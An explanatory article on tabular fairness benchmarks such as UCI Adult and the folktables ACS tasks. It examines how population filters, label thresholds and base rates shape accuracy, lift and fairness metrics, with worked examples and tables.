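# Population filters and base rates in tabular fairness benchmarks

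## What a tabular fairness benchmark is made of

A tabular fairness benchmark is a table of records about people, paired with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Researchers use it to test whether a prediction model treats groups of people differently. Each row describes one person. Most columns hold features, the facts a model may use, such as age, schooling and weekly working hours. One column holds the label, which is the true answer to the question. "Yes" is the positive label. Another column holds a protected attribute, such as sex or race, which researchers use to sort the people into groups.

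Researchers use these tables mostly to compare fairness interventions, which are methods meant to narrow the differences between groups. A researcher trains an ordinary model on part of the table and measures its accuracy and the gap between the groups on the rest, then applies an intervention and measures both again. A good intervention closes much of the gap and reduces accuracy only slightly.

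The base rate is the share of records with the positive label, in the whole dataset or in a single group. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) lists fifteen datasets in regular use, and among those with a binary label the base rate runs from about 6% to about 89%. Part of that spread comes from choices made by whoever built the dataset. A population filter is a rule that decides which records enter the dataset, such as "aged 18 to 35". A label threshold is the cutoff that turns a number into a yes-or-no label, such as income above $50,000. Raising the income threshold lowers the base rate, and dropping part-time workers almost certainly raises it.

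### UCI Adult

The best-known of these tables is UCI Adult, which Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi donated in 1996 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive of datasets. It has 48,842 records and 14 features, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. UCI's *Adult* (1996) gives the population filter in one line: older than 16, income above $100, more than zero working hours a week, and a survey weight above 1. (The Census Bureau computes a weight for each record so that the sample can represent the whole population.)

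The documentation gives the source of the records only as "1994 Census database", which could mean several surveys. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the records to the annual social and economic supplement of the 1994 Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 US households. They matched the columns one at a time, keeping a candidate only if every row of UCI Adult still had an exact counterpart in the survey. Thirteen of the fifteen columns matched exactly. The weight column did not, so they could not apply the part of the filter that uses it, and their reconstruction was slightly larger than UCI Adult, at 49,531 rows.

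A copy of the original documentation, *uci census codebook*, gives a base rate of 23.93%. Dropping the records with unknown values leaves 45,222 people and raises the base rate by 0.85 percentage points, to 24.78%. Dropping incomplete records is a population filter like any other, though few researchers would think of it as choosing a population.

By 2021, Ding and colleagues had found more than 300 fairness papers that used UCI Adult, the earliest from 2009. They objected to the dataset's age, its thin documentation and its $50,000 income threshold, which few women or Black workers reached in 1994.

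### The folktables tasks

Frances Ding, Moritz Hardt, John Miller and Ludwig Schmidt therefore built a set of successors and released them as a Python package, folktables. The records come from the American Community Survey (ACS), a mandatory survey that the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. The package offers five tasks for each year from 2014 to 2018 in each of the fifty states and Puerto Rico. Users can also define their own tasks and filters.

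| Task | Question (yes = positive label) | Population filter | Label threshold | Records, US 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Does the person earn more than $50,000 a year? | Older than 16; income above $100; at least 1 working hour a week; weight at least 1 | $50,000 | 1,664,500 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Does the person have public health insurance? | Younger than 65; income below $30,000 | None | 1,138,289 |
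| ACSMobility | Did the person live at the same address a year ago? | Older than 18 and younger than 35 | None | 620,937 |
| ACSEmployment | Is the person a civilian with a job, and at work? | Older than 16 and younger than 90; weight at least 1 | None | 3,236,107 |
| ACSTravelTime | Does the commute take more than 20 minutes? | Older than 16; civilian with a job, and at work; weight at least 1 | 20 minutes | 1,466,648 |

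The filters have different purposes. The ACSIncome filter copies UCI Adult's so that the new dataset can replace the old one. The ACSPublicCoverage filter selects people on low incomes who are too young for Medicare, the federal insurance for older Americans. The age limits in ACSMobility are meant to make the task harder, since more than 90% of the general population stays at the same address from one year to the next. The ACSTravelTime threshold is the national median commute.

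Some details are easy to get wrong. Ding and colleagues describe ACSMobility in their main text as covering people "between the ages of 18 and 35", but their exact rule excludes both ends, so the table holds people aged 19 to 34. The positive label marks people who stayed, although the appendix introduces the task as predicting who moved. In ACSEmployment, the negative label covers the unemployed, the retired, soldiers, and civilians who have a job but were away from it. For this reason, *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) warns that the task does not compare the employed with the unemployed.

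The released version of ACSEmployment may not apply its age filter. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024) reports 1,472,722 employed and 1,763,385 non-employed people in the 2018 task, a total of 3,236,107, and gives the same total for everyone in the folktables data. If both figures are right, the filter removed nobody, and the table includes small children labeled as not employed. This evidence is circumstantial, because Corrada-Emmanuel may have mistaken the size of the task for the size of the survey. For anyone who wants only ages 17 to 89, it is safer to apply the filter by hand and count the rows.

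### How researchers measure the gap

Suppose a model makes predictions for 200 people in two groups of equal size. The counts are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| True label yes | 40 | 20 |
| True label yes, model predicts yes | 30 | 14 |
| True label no | 60 | 80 |
| True label no, model predicts yes | 15 | 8 |
| All predictions of yes | 45 | 22 |

The base rate is 40% in group A, 20% in group B and 30% overall, so the group base-rate gap is 20 percentage points. These figures describe the people and don't depend on the model, while the fairness criteria describe the model's predictions. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definitions of these criteria, where Ŷ is the prediction, Y the true label and S the group.

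Demographic parity, which some papers call statistical parity, requires the same rate of positive predictions in both groups: P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B). It does not depend on the true labels. Here the rates are 45% and 22%, so the demographic parity gap is 23 points.

Equal opportunity requires the model to have the same true positive rate in each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B, Y = 1). The true positive rate is the share of people whose true label is yes for whom the model also predicts yes. It is 30 out of 40 in group A, or 75%, and 14 out of 20 in group B, or 70%, so the equal opportunity gap is 5 percentage points.

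Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people whose true label is no. The false positive rate is the share of these people whom the model wrongly marks as yes, here 15 out of 60 (25%) in one group and 8 out of 80 (10%) in the other. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate, so 15 points. Le Quy and colleagues add the two differences instead, which would give 20 points for the same predictions. Equalized odds figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same version.

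The same model, then, is 5 points from fair by one criterion and 23 points from fair by another.

### Three places to intervene

Pre-processing changes the training data. In-processing changes the training itself, usually by adding a fairness constraint or penalty to the training objective. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's outputs, for example by using a different cut-off for each group.

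Ding and colleagues compared a pre-processing and a post-processing method on ACSIncome for the whole United States, using a gradient-boosted decision tree, a standard model for tabular data. Without either method, the model was 81.7% accurate and predicted a high income for White people at a rate 17.7 percentage points higher than for Black people. Learning Fair Representations, the pre-processing method, re-encodes the data to hide group membership. It reduced accuracy to 78.7% and the gap to only 16.6 points. The post-processing method, which sets a separate cut-off for each group, reduced accuracy to 79.2% and the gap to 0.3 points.

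Researchers disagree about how far such a result generalizes. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says in-processing typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because the model optimizes for both at once, and recommends post-processing mainly for systems already in use. Ding and colleagues conjecture that on their datasets nothing beats adjusting the cut-offs. They argue that a well-tuned tree model probably comes close to the best accuracy possible with these features, and an earlier theorem shows that adjusting the cut-offs of such a model is optimal. Researchers can settle the disagreement only on benchmarks where the methods' scores differ by more than noise.

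### Use in 2025 and 2026

Both UCI Adult and folktables are still standard. Kenfack and colleagues built 120 test tasks in August 2026 by crossing all five folktables tasks with three protected attributes and eight states, and they restated the original filters. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) tests its method on UCI Adult, ACSEmployment and ACSPublicCoverage and calls all three popular benchmarks. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) uses UCI Adult alongside tables of criminal defendants and credit applicants. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) trains models on ACSPublicCoverage records from California and tests them on sets from eight states. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025), which is mainly about selecting features, also uses the employment task, with its 16-to-90 age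 range.

Papers that use the same task can still include different people. Kenfack and colleagues keep only White and Black Americans when race is the protected attribute. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses only the Utah records in ACSIncome and drops incomplete ones, which leaves 16,337 people. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) draws 50,000 records for its income task from about 843,000 in California, Texas and New York. Those states have just over a quarter of the country's population, but the pool is half the size of the national ACSIncome table, so the 843,000 figure probably counts people before any filter on age, income or hours. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) uses its own filter, keeping Californians older than 18 with a positive income and a recorded class of worker, and predicts income as a number instead of a yes or no.

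The *ACSIncome* documentation page for Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, describes a copy of the 2018 data that keeps income in dollars so that users can set the threshold.

### When a benchmark is informative

A benchmark is informative when its scores distinguish models that have learned from models that are guessing, distinguish methods from one another, and describe the benchmark's stated population. A filter can improve a benchmark in one of these respects and make it worse in another.

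In the invented table above, 140 of the 200 people have the label no, so a model that predicts no for everyone is right 70% of the time without learning anything. The example model is right 80.5% of the time, and only the difference of 10.5 percentage points is evidence of learning. That difference can be very small in real tasks. Ding and colleagues, for example, describe ACSMobility as potentially "low-signal".

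A benchmark needs enough people in each cell of the table to distinguish between methods. Group B has only 20 people with a true label of yes. If the model had found one more of them, its true positive rate for the group would have risen from 70% to 75%, closing the equal opportunity gap. Ding and colleagues ran into the same problem in their reconstruction of UCI Adult. At high income thresholds, so few positive cases remained that the confidence intervals around the equal opportunity gap were too wide to compare methods meaningfully.

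A result from ACSMobility applies only to people aged 19 to 34. Unless the researcher applies the survey weights, it describes only the survey's respondents in that age range. The folktables documentation calls for these weights whenever the sample is meant to represent the US population. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* does not use weights, so it limits its results to "the unweighted filtered sample". The choice of population can also change how well a method appears to work. When Ding and colleagues ran Learning Fair Representations on ACSIncome state by state, it cut the demographic parity gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others.

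## How much accuracy the base rate gives for free

A model can ignore every feature and still score well by giving everyone the more common label. In UCI Adult, 23.9% of people earn more than $50,000, so a model that predicts "no" for everyone is right 76.1% of the time. A researcher has to subtract this baseline from a model's accuracy to see what the model has learned.

Write b for the base rate and A for the model's accuracy on the test records. Then:

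- Majority-class baseline: M = max(b, 1 − b)
- Lift: L = A − M
- Share of errors removed: R = (A − M) / (1 − M)

The majority-class baseline is the accuracy of the best constant predictor, a model that gives every person the same prediction. With two labels, it is at least 50%. Lift is a model's accuracy minus that baseline, in percentage points. The share of errors removed is the lift divided by the baseline's error rate. It is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a model that only matches the baseline, and negative for one that does worse. The model in the invented example above has a lift of 10.5 points over a baseline of 70%, so it removes 10.5/30, or 35%, of the baseline's errors.

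Lift cannot exceed 1 − M, where M is the baseline accuracy, so a task with a 95% baseline leaves at most 5 points to gain. Dividing lift by the baseline's error rate corrects for this, but the result becomes unstable when that rate is tiny. At a 99% baseline, a one-point gain in accuracy moves the normalized lift from 0 to 1.

### The five folktables tasks

Ding and colleagues published the baseline for each of their tasks next to the accuracy of logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees. They used the 2018 data with at most 100,000 records from each state, trained on a random 80%, tested on the rest, and left both models at their default settings. The last three columns below are calculated from their figures.

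| Task | Baseline | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Lift, boosted trees (points) | Errors removed, logistic regression | Errors removed, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSEmployment | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 21.8 | 41% | 50% |
| ACSIncome | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% | 16.6 | 38% | 45% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% | 8.3 | 18% | 28% |
| ACSTravelTime | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% | 8.7 | 3% | 20% |
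| ACSMobility | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% | 2.1 | 0.4% | 8% |

Boosted trees remove 20% of the baseline's errors on ACSTravelTime and only 8% on ACSMobility, even though their raw accuracy is more than 10 points higher on ACSMobility. They reach 78.5% accuracy on both ACSEmployment and ACSPublicCoverage, but their gain over the baseline is far larger on ACSEmployment. Lift and the share of errors removed can also rank tasks differently. ACSTravelTime has slightly more lift than ACSPublicCoverage but a smaller share of errors removed, because its baseline makes more errors.

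The logistic regression result on ACSMobility is the most worrying for fairness research, because any fairness intervention on that model adjusts something that has learned almost nothing. The test set held at most about 124,000 people, so a lift of 0.1 points amounts to roughly 120 extra correct predictions. ACSTravelTime has the lowest accuracies of the five tasks but the largest gap between the two models, at 7.6 points.

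These shares depend on the model as well as the task. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024), which mainly tests language models on the folktables tasks, also reports results for XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees. XGBoost reached 70% accuracy on ACSTravelTime, removing about 31% of the baseline's errors, and 76% on ACSMobility, removing about 9%. The table above therefore gives a minimum for what the features allow. A share near 100% is unlikely, since Ding and colleagues think that even the best possible model would make many errors on these tasks.

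Raw accuracy also misleads when researchers compare the old income benchmark with the new one. Ding and colleagues' boosted trees were 86.4% accurate on their reconstruction of UCI Adult and 80.8% accurate on ACSIncome. If the reconstruction has UCI Adult's base rate, the trees made about 43% fewer errors than the majority-class baseline on the reconstruction and 48% fewer on ACSIncome.

The baseline can help show which people are in a table. As explained above, the released ACSEmployment may not apply its age filter. Corrada-Emmanuel's counts imply a baseline of 54.5%, with people without jobs in the majority, but Ding and colleagues' baseline is 56.7%. Removing about 640,000 people without jobs would make the employed the majority at 56.7%. Those people would be a fifth of the table, and about a fifth of Americans are 16 or younger. Ding and colleagues therefore probably trained their models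 on filtered data and reported the size of the unfiltered table, though their cap on large states could explain some of the difference. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* trained on 2.9 million employment records, more than a filtered table would hold.

### What happens when researchers leave the baseline out

Ding and colleagues' table follows better practice than much of the field. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) re-examined Tabula-8B, a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to read table rows as text and predict a missing value. They ran it on 165 public datasets and computed the baseline for each. The model's accuracy averaged 63.4%, which was 14.6 points above the baseline.

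Tabula-8B had no positive lift on 65 of the 165 datasets. In one of them, the task is to predict which patients have had a stroke. Tabula-8B was 94.9% accurate on it, the same as a model that predicts "no stroke" for everyone.

| Type of task | Datasets | Median lift (points) | Datasets with no positive lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels | 64 | 2.5 | 30 |
| Several labels | 55 | −0.3 | 30 |
| Number cut into quartiles | 46 | 32.9 | 5 |

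Most of the strong results come from the quartile tasks, where the model has to say which quarter of the distribution a number falls in. The paper's main text gives a median of 32.6 for these tasks. Each quarter holds about 25% of the records by construction, so the baseline is low and leaves plenty of room for lift. That lift isn't necessarily meaningful, because many of these tasks ask for a stock's closing price and supply its opening, high and low prices as features, and Gorla and Puduppully found test records from several of them in the model's training data.

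The 65 failures are less informative about conventionally trained models, because Tabula-8B had only four labeled examples for each prediction, too few to estimate a base rate. A model trained on thousands of records learns the base rate easily and seldom falls far below the baseline, and none of Ding and colleagues' ten results is far below it.

Gorla and Puduppully also checked five earlier papers on language models for tables and found that none reported a majority-class baseline. The omission matters less for the one that is a survey and for TabLLM, which used a measure that does not depend on the base rate the way accuracy does.

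Their own headline figure still uses raw accuracy. They fine-tuned a second model on general instructions, with no tables, and report that it recovers 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy on the tasks that do not use quartiles (58.6% against 63.5%). But the average baseline on those tasks is about 57%, so always guessing the most common label would recover about 90%. Measured by average lift over the baseline, the second model recovers only a quarter of Tabula-8B's performance, or 1.6 points out of 6.5.

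### Balanced accuracy, kappa and the area under the ROC curve

Instead of subtracting a baseline, a researcher can choose a measure that gives a constant predictor no credit. Three are common.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, where the true negative rate is the share of people with the label "no" whom the model classifies correctly. A constant predictor scores 100% on one of these rates and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is always 50%. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of a task where 1% of cases are positive. Always predicting "no" has an accuracy of 99% and a balanced accuracy of 50%.

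Cohen's kappa compares accuracy with the agreement expected by chance. If the model predicts "yes" for a share p of people, chance agreement is C = bp + (1 − b)(1 − p), and kappa is (A − C) / (1 − C). A constant predictor scores 0. The formula is the same as for the share of errors removed, with C in place of M. Because C is a weighted average of b and 1 − b, it never exceeds the baseline M, so kappa is never lower than the share of errors removed.

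The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, applies to models that give each person a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

One of Baygin and colleagues' worked examples shows how differently the measures behave. Among 1,000 people, 100 of them positive, a model correctly finds 80 of the positives and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 negatives, so its true positive rate is 80% and its true negative rate is 90%. The table holds those two rates fixed and changes only the base rate. Precision is the share of flagged people who are positive.

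| Base rate | Accuracy | Baseline | Lift (points) | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.0% | 50% | 35.0 | 85% | 0.70 | 88.9% |
| 10% | 89.0% | 90% | −1.0 | 85% | 0.53 | 47.1% |
| 1% | 89.9% | 99% | −9.1 | 85% | 0.12 | 7.5% |

Accuracy rises down the table because negatives, which the model classifies more accurately, make up a larger share of the data. The model gets no better at recognizing either kind of person. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) confirms the pattern over 9,261 combinations of prevalence (the base rate), true positive rate and true negative rate. Accuracy falls as positives become more common whenever the true negative rate is higher than the true positive rate.

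Balanced accuracy removes the effect of the base rate, so it doesn't show what share of the people a model flags are actually negative. At a base rate of 1%, a model can score 85% even though more than nine out of ten people it flags are negative. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) makes the same objection to sensitivity and specificity, the two rates that balanced accuracy averages, because they don't change with prevalence and so give only a partial view.

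Balanced accuracy stays constant across prevalences only while the true positive and true negative rates stay fixed, and in trained models they usually don't. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) measured models with a cut-off of 0.5 at different prevalences. Balanced accuracy followed a curve as positives became rarer, while AUC stayed mostly flat. This is probably because fewer people score above 0.5 when positives are rare, which lowers the true positive rate.

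Kappa does respond to false alarms, but it falls from 0.70 to 0.12 in the table with no change in either rate. Kappas from tasks with different base rates are therefore hard to compare. Kappa is more useful alongside lift. Gorla and Puduppully treat negligible or negative lift as a sign that a model has learned little beyond the most common label, yet only 12 of their 165 datasets have a negative kappa. On one bank-loan dataset, Tabula-8B has a lift of −4.2 points and a kappa of 0.105, so its predictions carry some information about the borrowers even though always guessing the most common label would be more accurate.

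AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on where the cut-off lies or whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance. Baygin and colleagues constructed three sets of predicted probabilities with the same AUC, 0.825. One set was close to accurate, one too cautious and one too extreme. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* reports that the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 7B had an AUC of 0.84 on ACSIncome, better than logistic regression's 0.79. But its accuracy was 37%, the base rate of high incomes, because it predicted a high income for everyone.

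### Does the baseline matter to researchers who report AUC?

If a model only has to rank, the majority-class baseline doesn't matter and the AUC to beat is 0.5. But fairness benchmarks rarely measure only ranking. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds all compare yes-or-no predictions, which depend on the cut-off. Gemma's AUC looks good, but on ACSIncome the model predicts the same class for everyone, so it has no gap between groups on any of the three criteria.

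AUC is also a poor measure of how much accuracy some interventions lose. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) evaluates a method that sets cut-offs, and reports AUC in place of accuracy for three of its eight domains. Changing a cut-off doesn't change the underlying scores, so their AUC stays the same even if accuracy falls. AUC can also overstate the loss. When Kenfack and colleagues added a fairness constraint to XGBoost on 12 tasks outside the folktables data, accuracy hardly moved, from 78.0% to about 77.7%, while AUC fell from 0.80 to about 0.70. The constrained method combines several models at random, which damages the scores much more than the decisions.

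The accuracy lost to an intervention is meaningful only relative to the model's lift. The post-processing method that Ding and colleagues tried on ACSIncome reduced accuracy by 2.5 points, about 13% of the model's 18.6-point lift. On ACSMobility, where the boosted trees' entire lift is 2.1 points, the same loss would make the adjusted model less accurate than a constant prediction.

Kenfack and colleagues report that FairTFM, their tabular model trained for fairness, improves fairness at "accuracy costs of 2–11%". The 11% is the relative drop in average accuracy over their 120 folktables tasks, from 77.0% for TabPFNv2.5, a strong ordinary model, to 68.8% for the strictest version of FairTFM. They give no majority-class baseline, but the five national baselines above average 64.0%. Measured against that average, lift falls from 13.0 points to 4.8, a loss of 63%.

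The baseline is an estimate, since their tasks cover eight states and sometimes only White and Black Americans. The loss would be about 75% if the true baseline were two points higher, and about 55% if it were two points lower. AUC falls much less, from 0.801 to 0.731, losing 23% of its distance above 0.5. FairTFM still ranks people fairly well, and most of the loss is in its yes-or-no predictions.

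### Skewed base rate or weak features?

Lift can be low either because the features are only weakly related to the label or because the base rate is so skewed that even good features rarely change the prediction.

Baygin and colleagues' example with a base rate of 10% shows how skew can prevent an informative model from improving accuracy. Of the 170 people whom the model flags, 47% are positive, compared with 2.4% of everyone else, so the flagged group has about twenty times the risk. But 47% is still less than half, so predicting "no" for the flagged people as well gives the highest accuracy, and the best achievable lift from the model's yes-or-no output is zero.

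Let q(x) be the probability that a person with features x has the rarer label. The most accurate model predicts that label only where q(x) is above one half. Its lift in accuracy over always predicting the more common label is the average of max(0, 2q(x) − 1) over everyone in the table, and no model can do better. People with q(x) below one half add nothing to this lift, however much their probabilities differ.

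On ACSMobility, 26.4% of people moved, so the most accurate model predicts that someone moved only if that person's features are at least about 2.8 times as common among movers as among stayers. On ACSTravelTime, a ratio of 1.3 is enough to predict the rarer label.

The features of the two tasks are much closer in predictive power than you would expect from the lifts. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* reports an XGBoost AUC of 0.74 on ACSMobility and 0.77 on ACSTravelTime, compared with 0.84 on ACSPublicCoverage, 0.90 on ACSIncome and 0.91 on ACSEmployment. ACSMobility's features are therefore the weakest of the five, but only slightly weaker than ACSTravelTime's.

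A rough calculation can separate the two causes. It assumes that the scores of people with each label follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and that the two means are √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) standard deviations apart, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The AUC and the base rate then determine the best possible accuracy, which is 76.0% for ACSMobility and 70.5% for ACSTravelTime. XGBoost's accuracy was very close to these figures, so the assumption seems reasonable here. The next step is to swap the two tasks' base rates.

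| | At ACSMobility's base rate | At ACSTravelTime's base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors removed with ACSMobility's AUC (0.74) | 9% | 27% |
| Errors removed with ACSTravelTime's AUC (0.77) | 14% | 32% |

Most of the difference between the tasks comes from the base rate. Because ACSTravelTime has a more even split, features no better than ACSMobility's would remove three times as many of the baseline's errors. The age filter already lowers ACSMobility's baseline accuracy, which would otherwise be above 90%.

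To isolate the effect of weak features, a researcher has to keep the people and the label the same and change only which features are used. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* did this on ACSIncome, where the base rate stayed at 37%. It gave language models two features, then added two at a time up to ten. AUC rose with each addition for every model it tested this way except the two smallest. Place of birth and race alone cannot predict income accurately, whatever the baseline.

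A low AUC from a single model may reflect the model's limits rather than uninformative features. Logistic regression on ACSTravelTime has an AUC of 0.58 and an accuracy of 56%, about the same as the baseline. The labels are split 56 to 44, so skew explains little of this. XGBoost reaches an AUC of 0.77 on the same columns, so they contain information that logistic regression could not use. If a strong model's AUC is also close to 0.5, the task needs better features. If its AUC is well above 0.5 but the lift is still small, a different population filter or label threshold may help.

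## Filtering by age

As Ding and colleagues describe them, all five folktables tasks include only people above or below a certain age. An age limit changes the base rate, because the share of people who have jobs, move house or earn more than $50,000 depends on age. It also makes age less useful as a predictor. For example, if an employment task excludes children, a model can't raise its accuracy by predicting that children don't have jobs.

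### Splitting the variance

Let Y be the label (1 for yes, 0 for no), A a person's age, and p(A) the base rate among people of that age. The variance of the label then splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[p(A)(1 − p(A))] + Var(p(A))

The left side equals b(1 − b), where b is the overall base rate. It measures how uncertain the label is before a model uses any features, and is largest when b is 50%.

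The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains among people of the same age. If 75% of 40-year-olds have jobs, each 40-year-old contributes 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 to the average. Only features other than age can reduce this term. The second term is the variance that age predicts. It is zero if every age has the same base rate, and it grows as the base rates differ more.

An age filter leaves p(A) the same for every age it keeps and changes only how much weight each age has in the averages. This is enough to change all three quantities.

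In an invented employment task, children are 20% of the population and none have jobs. People of working age are 60%, and 75% of them have jobs. The remaining 20% are older, and 15% of them have jobs. Overall, 48% of people have jobs, so predicting "no" for everyone is right 52% of the time. The best rule that uses only the age group predicts "yes" for people of working age and "no" for everyone else. It is right for all the children, 75% of the working-age group and 85% of the older group, or 82% of the population.

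| People kept | Base rate | Baseline | Accuracy from age group alone | Lift (points) | Var(Y) | Within age groups | Between age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 52% | 82% | 30 | 0.2496 | 0.1380 | 0.1116 |
| Working age and older | 60% | 60% | 77.5% | 17.5 | 0.2400 | 0.1725 | 0.0675 |
| Working age only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0 |

In the full population, age group accounts for 45% of the variance. Among people of working age, it accounts for none, and the age rule is only as accurate as the baseline. Raw accuracy falls by only 7 points, from 82% to 75%, but lift over the baseline falls from 30 points to zero.

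The filter lowers average accuracy because it removes the people whose labels were easiest to predict. It doesn't make any individual harder to predict, since a working-age person has a 75% chance of having a job with or without the children in the table. The age rule makes 18 errors per 100 people before the filter, and dropping only the children leaves the same 18 errors among 80 people.

### A reason to remove easy cases

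Suppose the invented task also includes disability as a feature. A fifth of working-age people have a disability, and 25% of them have jobs, compared with 87.5% of the others. Disability makes no difference to the predictions for children and older people. In the full population, a model that uses age and disability is 88% accurate, 6 points better than a model that uses only age. Among working-age people, it is 85% accurate, 10 points better than the age-only model.

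If two models make the same predictions for everyone the filter removes, filtering divides the difference between their accuracies by the fraction of people kept. Here the filter keeps 60% of people, so a difference of 6 percentage points becomes 6/0.6, or 10 points. This is an advantage in a benchmark meant to compare methods, because easy cases no longer dilute the differences.

The larger difference isn't stronger evidence, though, because the two models' predictions still differ for exactly the same people. A statistical test that compares models record by record depends only on the people whom exactly one model classifies correctly.

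### Range restriction and case mix

Psychologists who study selection tests call the loss of predictive information "range restriction". Robert Thorndike's *Personnel Selection* (1949) gives the classic example. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces admitted 1,036 candidates to pilot training regardless of their scores on the selection tests. Their combined test score had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training. Among the 136 candidates who would have met a stricter entry standard, the correlation was only 0.18. These 136 all had high scores, so differences between their scores could explain little of the variation in their success.

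For a straight-line relationship with even scatter around the line, a standard formula gives the size of the effect:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all candidates, r′ is the correlation among those selected, and u is the standard deviation of scores among those selected divided by that among all candidates. If r is 0.64 and selection halves the standard deviation, r′ is 0.38. If everyone selected has the same score, u and r′ are both 0. Similarly, age group predicts nothing when everyone in the data is of working age.

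Psychologists often apply the formula in reverse, using data on the people hired to estimate how well a test would work among all applicants. Benchmark users can rarely do this because the labels are binary, their relationship with age is far from linear, and a table without children contains no information about how often children work.

In clinical prediction, the corresponding idea is case mix, the distribution of patients' characteristics in the group used to test a model. A model developed on patients aged 20 to 90 will usually have a lower AUC among patients aged 65 to 75, even if every risk it predicts is correct, because those patients are more alike. For example, suppose age is the only predictor and is normally distributed with the same standard deviation in patients with and without the disease. If the AUC is 0.80 and that standard deviation halves while the odds ratio per year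 of age stays the same, the AUC falls to 0.66.

Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed a way to separate this effect from a real failure of the model. The researcher calculates how well the model would perform in the new group if all its predicted risks were correct, and treats only actual performance below that level as evidence of a failure.

The same check works for a population filter. In the invented task, a model trained on everyone gives each working-age person a 75% chance of having a job. If that probability is right, the model's expected accuracy among working-age people is 75%. Its actual accuracy is also 75%, so the drop from 82% is due entirely to case mix.

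### Did the age filter make ACSMobility harder?

Ding and colleagues say that keeping only young adults "increases the difficulty of the prediction task". Kenfack and colleagues say the same filter makes the task less imbalanced. These claims are different, because a task can become less imbalanced without its features becoming less useful for distinguishing people who moved from people who stayed.

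The filter lowered the baseline from above 90% to 73.6%, and boosted trees gain only 2.1 points over that. Nearly all of the fall in raw accuracy therefore comes from the baseline. Training the same model on all ages and comparing the lift and the AUC would show whether the features also became less useful. Ding and colleagues' results table covers only the filtered task, but their figures allow an estimate.

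People aged 19 to 34 make up about 19% of the survey. If exactly 90% of the whole survey stayed at the same address, the rate for everyone else must be about 94%. The variance of the label is 0.09 in the whole survey, and the difference between young adults and everyone else accounts for about 7% of it. The filter removes that 7%, but the variance among the young adults it keeps is 0.19, more than twice that of the whole survey.

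The age filter removed variation that would have been useful for ranking. In the whole survey, knowing only whether a person is aged 19 to 34 gives an AUC of about 0.67. But it would not improve accuracy, because staying is the more likely outcome both for young adults and for everyone else. Age alone can improve accuracy over always predicting the more common outcome only if the base rate is below 50% at some ages and above 50% at others.

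The normal approximation used earlier to compare ACSMobility with ACSTravelTime also shows how much lift is possible at a 90% baseline.

| AUC among all ages | Best possible lift (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.80 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 0.84 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.90 | 2.3 | 23% |

Among young adults, XGBoost has an AUC of 0.74, a lift of about 2.4 points, and removes 9% of errors. Without the filter, it would need an AUC of about 0.84 to remove the same share of errors and slightly more than 0.90 to match the lift in points. Adding age differences back would raise the AUC, but probably not by that much.

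The filter therefore probably made ranking somewhat harder and made it easier to tell from accuracy whether a model had learned anything. The accuracies of a good model and a constant predictor differ by about two points with the filter, and might differ by less than half a point without it. Even two points leaves very little room for comparing fairness interventions.

The filter also avoids a labeling problem. The survey records no previous address for babies under one year old, and the task gives the label "stayed" only to people recorded as having stayed. Anyone who removes the age filter but keeps these babies will label them all as movers.

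### Does ACSEmployment include children?

The published row count for ACSEmployment, 3,236,107, suggested that the released task might not apply its age filter. Output from the package settles the question, at least for the version that produced it.

NannyML's *US Census Employment dataset* documents an example dataset for a software library that monitors models after deployment. The code loads the folktables task ACSEmployment for Massachusetts from 2014 to 2018 and prints the first five rows, which describe people aged 30, 24, 5, 5 and 83. Both five-year-olds are labelled as not employed. The code doesn't add or remove anyone before printing the rows, so the children come from the folktables task itself.

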